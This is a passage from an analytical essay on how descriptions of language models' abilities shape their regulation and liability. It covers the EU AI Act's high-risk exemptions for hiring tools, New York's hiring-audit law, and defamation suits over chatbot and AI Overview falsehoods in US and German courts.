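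Ten industry associations, led by the Software Alliance, published a statement the same month opposing any legal liability for developers of general-purpose models. According to the AI Now Institute, they warned that liability would damage open-source development, and gave the example of a lone programmer who releases a document-reading tool and is then held liable for uses nobody could predict. AI Now called this a caricature, noting that only a handful of very rich companies could afford to build the largest models, and that letting customers send requests to a model is not the same as publishing it. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, its design and how it had assembled the training data.

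AI Now argued for more regulation in 2023, the year Gebru, Hanna and others pressed the EU to keep general-purpose models within the scope of the law. Although it complained of "breathless hype" around ChatGPT, listed cases in which language models had failed to give meaningful answers, and quoted the definition of a stochastic parrot, it wanted more regulation because developers choose the training data and the design, and a company that later builds a product on the model can't easily inspect or correct those choices. It also thought that treating generative AI as exceptional "underplays inherent risks" and helps developers justify leaving it out of the law.

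So the people who had the lowest opinion of language models asked for the strictest rules, while companies that promoted the models as a scientific turning point asked for looser ones. The underregulation argument predicts the reverse. The episode also gives little support to the accountability argument, because AI Now's reasons for regulating developers would apply even if the model were brilliant.

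The companies got much of what they wanted. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 no longer suggested that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk, and it left out the amendment on text that passes for human work. It instead included a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", such as risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the new category. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. The documents show that OpenAI requested changes similar to those lawmakers later made, but not how much its request mattered, since larger companies were lobbying for the same thing.

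### What the final Act asks of model developers

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 with separate rules for general-purpose models, which it defines partly by what they can do. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) quotes the definition, which requires a model to display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Legislators would have had no use for this category if they had thought language models could do very little.

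Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. If another company builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk product, the model's developer must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that company needs to comply with the law. This last duty applies even if the model is released under an open-source licence.

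Wang and Barocas doubt that rules aimed at models can do much. They contrast generative models with predictive ones, which developers build for a single task. If a company trains a program to predict which applicants will still be in the job after a year, an auditor can run it on set-aside records of past employees and count its mistakes for men and for women. A general-purpose model has no single task to check. Auditors can give it test questions about reasoning or bias, but the results may be a poor guide to how it will treat job applicants once an employer has written its own instructions for it. Regulators who want one rule for every use must rely on features such as a model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are easy to measure but only loosely related to harm. Wang and Barocas call the resulting rules broad in scope but "shallow in substance", and would rather regulate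 particular uses.

Their objection assumes that language models are versatile, so it doesn't play them down. It also doesn't answer all of AI Now's case, because an employer can test how a hiring tool treats applicants but can't find out what the developer put in the training data. The Act is meant to cover both development and use by regulating the model lightly and certain uses heavily, so it matters how those uses are defined.

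### Which tasks escape the high-risk rules

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. The list includes AI systems intended for recruitment or selection, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems from the high-risk category.

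In its white paper, OpenAI had asked lawmakers not to classify software as high-risk for drafting job descriptions, or for drafting exam questions that a person would then choose from. According to Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now, lawmakers later added an exemption that "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI", because it removed from the high-risk category systems that merely aid human decisions or have no material impact on them.

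Under the final wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It has to meet at least one of four conditions. The system must be intended

- to perform a narrow procedural task,
- to improve the result of an activity that a person has already completed,
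- to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or
- to perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, is meant to make these vague phrases easier to apply. The draft is not binding, but Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects regulators to start from the Commission's reading of the law. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. The examples below come from the draft.

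| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Checking an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Scoring applications, or marking documents as "useful" and "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging errors or contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns | Auditing anonymised records of past hiring for inconsistencies | Auditing recruiters' decisions while evaluating their personal characteristics |
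| Preparatory task | Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision | Recommending how to decide a particular claim |

A tool's provider, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, starts classifying it by looking at its intended purpose. If that purpose is on the list, adding a human reviewer does not remove the tool from it. For example, a program that ranks job candidates stays on the list even if the provider tells recruiters that they must approve every decision, because the program is still meant for evaluating candidates. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the software's own task is minor.

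Next, the provider has to check whether the tool profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely performance at work. Predicting from people's records how well they would do a job is profiling, but sorting them by age or height isn't necessarily. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes that this rule excludes a substantial proportion of personnel software from the exemption.

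If the tool does not profile anyone, the provider decides whether it meets one of the conditions. There is no further test of how dangerous the tool is. The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also wants providers to judge connected programs together, so that a vendor can't exempt a ranking system by splitting it into five modules and calling each one procedural.

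The provider makes this judgement itself, before the product goes on sale. It has to write down its reasons, enter the system in a public EU database, and show its assessment to the authorities if they ask. The authorities can reclassify the product and can fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But nobody has to approve the exemption in advance, and the provider saves money by deciding that its product does very little.

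### One language model, two hiring tools

Suppose a software company builds two products on the same language model. The first ranks job applicants by scoring each application out of 100 against the job description, then shows the recruiter the top five. The second summarises each application in a paragraph of about 100 words and leaves the recruiter to choose.

The ranking tool is high-risk. The Commission's draft describes almost the same product, including the list of the top five candidates, and classifies it as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions. The tool also evaluates how suitable each person is for a job, which is very likely profiling. The company could not avoid the classification by pointing out that the model only predicts the next token. Showing that the scores were hardly better than chance would not help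 either, because an inaccurate ranking can still keep someone from getting an interview.

The summariser is harder to classify, and none of the draft's hiring examples is a summariser. The closest exempt product recognises information in CVs and arranges it in a database that recruiters can search. The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks, so the Commission also seems to have had trouble telling the two apart. If the summariser does little more than list each applicant's degrees, employers and dates in a fixed order, the company has a good case for an exemption.

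If a summariser writes "Capable analyst with limited leadership experience," it is assessing the applicant. The draft treats qualitative judgements as evaluation, just like scores, and says that a system that evaluates a particular case isn't doing preparatory work. Such a summariser should therefore be high-risk, even though it never ranks anyone.

Many summaries will fall somewhere between a list of facts and an opinion. Suppose an applicant spent two years caring for a parent and then won an industry prize. A summary that mentions the two-year gap but omits the reason and the prize is accurate, but it makes the applicant look worse. In an example about visa applications, the Commission exempts software that files documents in folders only if it does not filter out or hide any of them. A 100-word summary of a four-page application has to leave things out. By that analogy, a provider would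 struggle to claim the exemption for a tool that selects which facts to include, at least when recruiters read the summary instead of the application. The draft doesn't settle this, and a vendor could reasonably argue that the recruiter can still open the full application with one click.

If the company feeds the summaries into the ranking tool, the whole arrangement is high-risk. If it sells the summariser as a chat assistant and a recruiter types "which five should I interview?", the assistant does the same job as the ranking tool, but whether it is legally high-risk depends on what the company offered it for. The law firm Paul, Weiss reads the draft as saying that a general ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service won't protect a provider whose marketing or instructions make such uses foreseeable. The provider has to exclude them "clearly, concretely and coherently" in all its materials.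 This narrows the argument OpenAI made in 2022. A developer can still say that its model is not high-risk by itself, but not while advertising how well the model screens applicants.

The draft treats OpenAI's example of the job description similarly. It exempts software that writes up a list of tasks and qualifications supplied by a recruiter, but not software that selects the qualifications, because those requirements affect who can get the job. Software trained on a firm's past hiring might require qualifications just because the firm's existing staff have them.

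One of the company's products is high-risk and the other might not be, even though both run on the same language model. The difference is the software's role, meaning how much of the decision it takes over. Saying that the software "just summarises" plays down this role, which helps a company under Article 6(3). Calling it "just autocomplete" doesn't help, because that plays down its ability instead. A company can therefore say its software only summarises while making extravagant claims about how clever it is. Greater ability may even enlarge a summariser's role, since recruiters who find the summaries reliable have less reason to open the applications.

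### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of these high-risk rules applies to hiring tools yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amended the Act and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III.

The delay may last longer for some products. A hiring tool already on the market when the rules take effect can stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly, and the vendor can keep selling new copies. A private employer could therefore be using an exempt ranking tool years from now, though tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Replacing the language model inside an exempt tool with a better one might well count as a significant change, which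 would give vendors a reason to keep the old one.

Lawmakers said they postponed the rules because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules, and complying without either was expected to cost too much. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission also missed its February deadline for the guidelines, and that this delay helped to speed the Omnibus through. More than 110 European businesses were among those that had lobbied for a two-year pause. Applicants have less protection in the meantime, but the postponement does not appear to have happened because lawmakers thought AI was trivial, which would have made it good evidence for the underregulation argument.

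The Omnibus left the four conditions and the profiling rule unchanged. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that they had decided were exempt from the strict rules. According to Paul, Weiss, the Parliament and the member states kept registration after the EU's data protection authorities objected, though they shortened the form. Without the register, outsiders would have had no list of these systems. Providers keep their reasons for the exemption in their own files until an authority asks for them.

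The Omnibus made the law stricter in one area, with a ban that depends on what software can do. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers any system whose "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such output foreseeable and reproducible, if the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent it. A general-purpose image generator can therefore fall under the ban even if its developer intended it for other uses.

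This harm comes from what the software does well, and lawmakers responded by making the developer responsible for what the system can do. A legislature that regarded generative AI as a toy would probably not have passed the same provision, so people who worry about underclaiming could fairly cite it as an example of what lawmakers do once they take a capability seriously. However, the abuse was already widespread by then, and lawmakers may have reacted to the victims more than to any general view of AI.

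### New York's hiring law and the missing audits

New York City also regulates hiring software according to how much it contributes to a decision. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers only automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. Employers that use one must commission an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

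In Europe the classification depends mainly on what the provider intends the product to do. In New York it depends on how the employer uses it, so two employers can buy the same ranking tool and have different duties. Suppose one interviews everyone who scores above 80 and never opens the other applications. The software has clearly replaced a recruiter's decision. The other employer's recruiters read every application, agree on a shortlist, and then check the scores to see whether they missed anyone. That employer can argue that the tool assists its recruiters only slightly.

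The employer makes this judgement, and if it concludes that the law doesn't cover its tool, it has no audit to publish. Someone who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell why. The company may not use hiring software, may use it in a way the law doesn't cover, may have honestly misread a vague phrase, or may be breaking the law. A count of missing audits combines all these cases, so even if very few employers published audits, outsiders couldn't tell whether most were evading their duties.

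The European register partly solves this problem because a provider that exempts its own hiring tool has to publicly record the exemption, which journalists, unions and regulators can then investigate. New York could similarly require every employer that uses hiring software to state publicly whether it considers the tool covered, and why. Companies would still have an incentive to describe the software's role as minor.

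Calling its software unintelligent doesn't help an employer avoid an audit in New York, because the rule depends on how much the software does. Crude software has replaced human judgement if it discards half the applications. Arranging interview times doesn't replace that judgement, even when a brilliant assistant does it. The employer would do better to argue that people make the real decisions, which can be true and which an investigator could check against the employer's own records. If the software rejected 900 of 1,000 applicants and the records show that no recruiter opened their applications, the software made those decisions.

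## Defamation by chatbot: the autocomplete comparison and the warning that models err

Someone who sues for defamation must show, roughly, that the defendant published a false statement of fact that hurts their reputation. When a chatbot produces the falsehood, the company behind it can play down the output in two ways. It can compare the model to a search engine, which only passes on what other people wrote, so the statement is somebody else's. Or it can say that everyone knows chatbots make things up, so no sensible reader would take the output as fact. In US law, the first argument would give the company immunity, and the second would mean there was no defamation.

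The more a company stresses that its model invents things, the harder it is for the company to argue that other people supplied the content.

### What Section 230 covers

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from liability for content that others supply. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Meta. Under the three-part test that courts commonly apply, the company must run an "interactive computer service", the claim must treat it as the publisher or speaker, and the content must come from someone else. The third part is a problem for chatbot companies, because a company loses its protection if it is responsible for creating or developing the content even "in part".

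Every website arranges what its users post, so courts had to decide how much arranging counts as developing the content. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the test many of them adopted, which is whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In a case about Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, a federal appeals court protected the site from liability for its open text box, where users could describe the flatmate they wanted, even if some of the descriptions led to discrimination. The court did not extend that protection to a search system the site had designed to limit listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

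Search engines did well under this test. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man searched for his own name on Google and found an entry that wrongly linked him to a case about indecency with a child. Google's software had produced the excerpt automatically, removing spaces and changing the font. A federal appeals court held that these edits did not materially contribute to the defamatory meaning, so Section 230 barred the suit. In *Obado v. Magedson*, a trial court applied the same protection to autocomplete. The plaintiff complained that a search engine suggested the word "criminal" alongside his name. The court reasoned that such a suggestion showed only that "other websites and users have connected plaintiff's name" with the term.

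Neither court's reasoning depended on how clever the software was. Both found other people's words behind what the user saw, and that was enough.

### The claim that ChatGPT works like autocomplete

In March 2023 Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, argued in the Techdirt article *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* that the same protection should cover ChatGPT. She drew on the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram's description of ChatGPT as a program that continues text in a reasonable way, and on his suggestion that writing an essay had turned out to be an easier computation than people assumed. She concluded that the technology was "not sophisticated enough to operate outside of human-aided guidance and control", which made it "functionally akin" to a search engine or autocomplete.

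Her legal argument followed from this description. ChatGPT's output, she wrote, is "entirely composed of third-party information scraped from the web", so turning that information into an answer is much like making a search snippet. She also likened ChatGPT to the blank text box on Roommates.com, because it produces nothing until a user types something. She admitted that defendants would have a hard time in court, and that suits over defective product design might get around Section 230. But she thought immunity was good policy, because without it developers would have to guard against every query that could cause harm, and small developers would struggle to survive the lawsuits.

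This framing plays down what the models can do and leads directly to a request for less liability, as one would expect from the underregulation argument. The Congressional Research Service summarised the framing for lawmakers that December, alongside the opposing view.

Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, had argued the opposite in a Lawfare article: a model that drafts text in response to a request at least helps to create that text, so Section 230 won't protect the company. He didn't welcome this result, and warned that companies would deploy language models far less widely and censor legitimate speech to avoid lawsuits. He and Miers feared much the same consequences but disagreed about what the software does. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the statute, agreed with Perault on the law. Cox said in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal,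 "Section 230 will not be a defense". Courts don't have to follow what legislators say about a law 27 years after passing it, but Cox and Perault were reading its words in the ordinary way.

The dispute depends on whether Miers is right that all of the output is third-party content. She has a point about the words, because a model's parameters come largely from other people's writing. But defamation consists of claims, and a new claim can be made entirely of old words. A kidnapper who makes a ransom note from letters cut out of a newspaper uses only third-party content, but the newspaper didn't write the note. Similarly, next-token prediction can produce a sentence that doesn't appear in any source.

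The premise fails most clearly when a model hallucinates an accusation, because no other provider supplied the information. The law professor Eugene Volokh wrote in 2023 that immunity in that situation would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone".

In the comments under her article, Miers conceded that the remixing argument was not the strongest one. She preferred to argue that the user who types the query creates the content. This works when someone tells a chatbot to write a news story about a neighbour's arrest for theft, because the user has supplied the accusation. It works less well when the user only asks a question. In a case decided in May by LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, someone searched Google twice, six days apart, for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam". The first AI summary made several accusations, including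 that the publisher failed to unlock digital content that customers had paid for. The second accused it of charging for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many customers could not remember. The search words were the same both times, so they can't explain why the accusations changed.

Miers's premise is true for some outputs, though. If a newspaper falsely reports that a dentist has lost her licence and a chatbot repeats the report accurately, the newspaper is the source of the falsehood and the dentist can sue it. The Congressional Research Service quotes scholars who place generative AI on "something like a spectrum" between a search engine that retrieves and an engine that creates, and expects the answer to vary by product.

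Miers has since changed both her description of chatbots and her legal conclusion. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, she calls them "tightly controlled, expressive systems reflecting the intentions of their developers" and says they do more than remix other people's content. She concludes that their providers are at least partly creators and so fall outside Section 230. She now wants a new kind of immunity designed for generative AI. Her change of mind suggests that the description mattered to the argument, though courts' growing reluctance to stretch Section 230, which she had already noticed in 2023, may also have contributed.

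### Meta's advertising tool

A federal judge in California reached the question in March 2026 in a fraud case, *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors had lost money on Chinese penny stocks after responding to scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, the plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates more text and images to promote an advertiser's message. A scammer who entered a promise of astronomical weekly returns would get back a batch of advertisements that included the promise and new text from the tool.

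Meta claimed immunity, and Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case on that ground. He wrote that the tool would not have come up with the wording without the scammers, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scam advertisements. Section 230 applied there because the scammers had written the falsehoods themselves, whereas in the first case Meta's software had allegedly written some of the false statements. A much cruder program that filled templates with invented promises would presumably have put Meta in the same position.

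Seeborg thought even a quick look would have shown that the advertisements were suspicious. Meta answered that software, not people, had reviewed them, but Seeborg also rejected this argument. He replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not claim ignorance just because it had "tasked some software program with doing the first pass". This is close to the accountability argument that the company remains responsible because the reviewer was mere software. Goldman, a law professor who studies internet law, finds the reasoning superficial because the judge never explained when a company counts as knowing what its software has processed.

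But Seeborg dismissed the investors' suit in June, less than three months after the March ruling. To get past Section 230, the investors had argued that Meta helped to write the false statements. Seeborg held that a suit about false statements that lead people to buy shares is really a securities claim, and that a federal statute blocks such suits under state law. Another judge in the same district followed this reasoning in July. The March ruling is thus one judge's reading of unproven allegations.

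Companies accused of defamation have been reluctant to claim immunity and have put much more effort into arguing that nobody should believe their products' output. By the end of 2023, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had claimed immunity in the first two American suits over false AI statements, and Google left it out of its November 2025 motion to dismiss a Delaware case.

### What the Georgia court decided in *Walters*

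A statement that no reasonable reader would take as fact is not libel. AEI, a Washington think tank, cites the preacher Jerry Falwell, who lost a libel claim against Hustler magazine over a parody advertisement that accused him of preaching drunk and having sex with his mother. The jury decided that no reasonable reader would believe the advertisement.

*Walters v. OpenAI* began when Frederick Riehl, a journalist, used ChatGPT to research a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. He gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint and asked for a summary. ChatGPT warned him that it could not open the link and had no information about the period in which the complaint was filed. After several failed attempts, it produced a summary anyway, in which Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights commentator, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. *What Walters v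 OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes the accusation as "entirely fabricated". Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that it was false, and Walters sued OpenAI.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), OpenAI asked the court to decide the case without a trial, relying on the "prominent warnings and disclaimers laced throughout the ChatGPT site". According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company also suggested while the case was pending that ChatGPT's outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really count as fact. This is the autocomplete idea turned into a legal argument, and it is a poor guide to how people read, because the reader sees a flat statement that a man embezzled money, without the probabilities behind it.

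Judge Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on narrower grounds than that. She gave three reasons, each sufficient by itself.

The first was that the statement had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if readers could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. Cason held that a reader in Riehl's position could not. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, he knew from experience that it gives "flat-out fictional responses", and ChatGPT had told him that it could not read the document it then summarised.

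Her second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer argued that "a prudent man" would not release a system that makes up random false statements about people. Cason answered that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise a developer would be liable for every error its language model made, however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucinations, and Walters offered no evidence in reply.

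Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The disclaimers were important to the first reason, though Riehl's experience and ChatGPT's specific warnings also mattered. They played a smaller part in the second, as one sign that OpenAI had taken care, and no part in the third. Walters would still have lost for lack of damages if OpenAI had published no disclaimer. The judge relied on a deflating description of ChatGPT, but the outcome did not depend on it.

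*Walters* is a weak precedent because it is a trial court's decision about one reader, who sat on the foundation's board, knew that ChatGPT hallucinates and soon found that the accusation was false. Eric Goldman writes in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the suit was so bad that one can learn only a limited amount from the result.

### What a general disclaimer defence would reward

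Some lawyers have nevertheless read the decision broadly. The law firm Benesch summarises it as holding that ChatGPT's output had no defamatory meaning because OpenAI explicitly warns users that it may be inaccurate. On this reading, any company could avoid liability by putting one sentence under the chat window. Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough, this kind of litigation is moot.

The person a chatbot defames usually never sees the warning that models err and has not agreed to anything. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant and reads that she has a conviction for fraud. The landlord has seen the warning, but has nine other applicants and no reason to spend an afternoon checking the claim for the tenant's sake, so she loses the flat.

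A general disclaimer defence would also reward companies for seeming unreliable. If a model is wrong one time in five, readers learn to check it, and the company can argue that no reasonable reader believes it. That argument weakens if the company cuts the error rate to one in ten thousand, because readers then sensibly stop checking, and anyone the model still defames has a better claim that people took the falsehood as fact. The company could try to advertise the model's accuracy to customers while stressing its mistakes in court.

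The fault requirement creates the opposite incentive. Cason gave OpenAI credit for its efforts to reduce hallucinations, so a company that stopped trying would risk losing on negligence or malice even if its disclaimers still worked. Goldman sees a problem here too, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts judge it. Still, the two rules together create a less perverse incentive than the disclaimer rule would alone, and later courts have been slow to adopt the disclaimer rule.

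### Google's summaries in Munich and Berlin

The Munich case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Two related publishing companies objected to the pair of summaries about scams described above. When a user typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam". The first summary then began with "yes" and said that the company was known for dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to firms with which, according to a sworn statement, they had no connection. It also advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

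Google argued that it was only a search engine automatically displaying other people's information. Under German case law, a search engine normally has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. LG München I held that this rule did not apply because the overview was Google's own statement. The overview answered the question in new wording, arranged the material under new headings, added advice and, most importantly, made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court attributed it to Google because Google had introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

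The judges also considered autocomplete, which German law treats more strictly than American law does. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine is in principle responsible for its suggestions because its own program combines the words, although it normally has to act only once it learns of a possible violation. The American court in *Obado* had treated such suggestions as evidence of what other people had typed or published, so even a literal autocomplete feature has no fixed legal status. The Munich judges thought the overview went well beyond autocomplete in any case, because it formulated an answer, while autocomplete only proposes a query.

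If the judges had accepted the comparison with search, the publishers might have had nobody to sue. The websites the summary drew on had never made the accusations, and Google would have had to act only if the falsehood was obvious, but this one took some checking. The judges cited this gap as a further reason to hold Google responsible. Volokh had much the same worry about Section 230.

At the hearing Google said that users know not to trust AI information blindly and can follow the links to check it. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it by researching further. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. Google's argument also undermined its own account of the product's purpose, since a summary that everyone has to verify saves little time. The court was addressing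 what users supposedly know about AI and did not rule on a written disclaimer. It noted that the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so a prominent warning could still matter in another case.

One deflating description did influence the judges, and it counted against Google. Some of the accusations were opinions, which German law protects more strongly than false statements of fact, so the court had to weigh Google's freedom of expression against the publishers' reputation. In line with the accountability argument, it gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinions and they expressed no one's conviction. This point probably did not decide the case, because the opinions also rested on false facts and the court did not need it for the false factual claims.

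The publishers had an easier task than Walters because they wanted an order to stop the statements, for which German law requires neither fault nor proof of financial loss. They could not have used data protection law, which covers only natural persons. The court granted most of the order, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google's summaries had changed in the meantime, but the court reasoned that the algorithms might produce the old accusations again. On 12 June, Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026) reported that the company would appeal. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not the basic way AI Overviews display web content.

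Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court accepted the comparison with search in a case with different facts. A perfume brand complained that AI Overviews mentioned its trademarks while directing users to sellers of cheaper "scent twins". According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the court found that users would see the text as a search format and not as Google's own advertising. Each statement linked to a matching search result, and the summary largely kept to what those results contained. The rulings do not strictly conflict, because trademark law has its own test. Together they suggest that the comparison with search works better when the software stays close to its sources, which is also when Miers's premise is most nearly true.

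### *Starbuck* and *Keene*

Two American judges have since refused to dismiss defamation suits against Google. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) ruled in July on a complaint that Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, filed in the Delaware Superior Court. Starbuck lists 22 outputs from Google's AI tools between August and October 2025, including accusations that he committed sexual assault and abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and a statement that he shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of this is true, and for the purposes of its motion to dismiss, it accepted that an AI output can be defamatory.

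Citing *Walters* for both points, Google argued that its accuracy warnings prevented any reasonable person from relying on the output and also negated malice. Adams called *Walters* "inapposite", mainly because the Georgia court had decided it after the parties exchanged evidence. Starbuck's complaint did not mention the disclaimers and Google had not supplied them as an exhibit, so the Delaware court could not tell what they said or who had seen them, and it left the issue for later. Delaware law also does not require a plaintiff to show that a recipient actually believed the statement, unlike the test Google took from *Walters*.

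Starbuck has a much better argument about fault than Walters had. In Walters's case, no evidence suggested that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the particular answer Riehl received would be false. Starbuck says he complained publicly about Google's AI from December 2023, corresponded with an employee about it, and then sent Google two letters in July and August 2025, before all 22 outputs. A general warning that a model errs is a less convincing answer to someone who has already pointed out the error. But the court has not seen the letters, and Starbuck still has to prove that the people responsible for the outputs knew about the falsehoods or were reckless.

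Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that Starbuck could not call the AI a habitual liar and then rely on those statements. Delaware requires only that the claims in a complaint be possible, so the court would not rule out that the AI can review its own design and had reported it accurately.

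Google's objection was sensible. A model has no count of the users who received a falsehood unless someone connects it to records that contain one, and a confession prompted by a leading question may be just another plausible continuation. The court used the model's figure to infer that people other than Starbuck had read the accusations. A judge more inclined to see the model as just autocomplete might have ignored the figure. Playing down the model would then have helped Google, the opposite of what the accountability argument predicts. This effect may not last, since the parties can now find out what the AI had access to.

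The second ruling came from a federal court in Illinois on 14 September, and Volokh reported it the same day in Reason. Jimmy Keene is a former prison informant for the FBI whose memoir became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" read in Google's AI Overviews that he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. Each overview cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the falsehood. Keene complained three times, and he says Google apologised each time.

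According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google told the court in January that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that its overviews conveyed facts. Judge Thomas Durkin declined to consider the label, which says that overviews "may include mistakes", because whether users saw it is a factual dispute for later. Keene's lawyer had run test searches in which it did not appear. The judge also rejected Google's other argument, that users could click the link and find the truth. He reasoned that a citation makes a statement look better supported, and that readers have no reason to click unless something makes them doubt the statement.

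Durkin also explained why *Walters* did not help Google. Riehl had asked a chatbot he knew to be unreliable to produce a piece of work, and had received several signs that something was wrong, whereas somebody who types a name into Google is looking for facts. Durkin quoted Google's own description of search as connecting users to "relevant and reliable information". That description made it harder for the company to argue that nobody trusts what appears at the top of the page. He let the case continue over three of the four overviews. The fourth had said only that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", and Keene had pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs.

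Google may still win both American cases. *Walters* survived a motion to dismiss in January 2024 but ended in OpenAI's favour 16 months later. The table therefore gives the stage at which each court ruled.

| Case and court | Date | Deflating argument | What the court did with it | Stage of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia Superior Court | 19 May 2025 | ChatGPT's errors and warnings mean that no reasonable reader takes its output as fact | Accepted it for a reader in Riehl's position, and gave two other sufficient reasons | Summary judgment for OpenAI |
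| *Bouck v. Meta*, federal court, California | 24 March 2026 | The content belongs to the advertisers who use the AI tool | Rejected it on the facts alleged | Dismissed on 11 June under securities law |
| 26 O 869/26, Munich Regional Court I | 28 May 2026 | AI Overviews only display other people's content, and users know not to trust AI blindly | Rejected both claims, without ruling on a written disclaimer | Preliminary injunction; Google announced an appeal |
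| 52 O 62/26, Berlin Regional Court II | 1 June 2026 | An AI Overview is a search format, not Google's own advertising | Accepted it, in a trademark dispute | First-instance ruling for Google |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware Superior Court | 24 July 2026 | Disclaimers prevent reasonable reliance and negate malice | Left it for a fuller record | Motion to dismiss denied |
| *Keene v. Google*, federal court, Illinois | 14 September 2026 | A label and links show that overviews are only "starting points" | Left the label for later and rejected the argument about links | Going forward on three of four overviews |

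## The Hamburg regulator's view that language models hold no personal data

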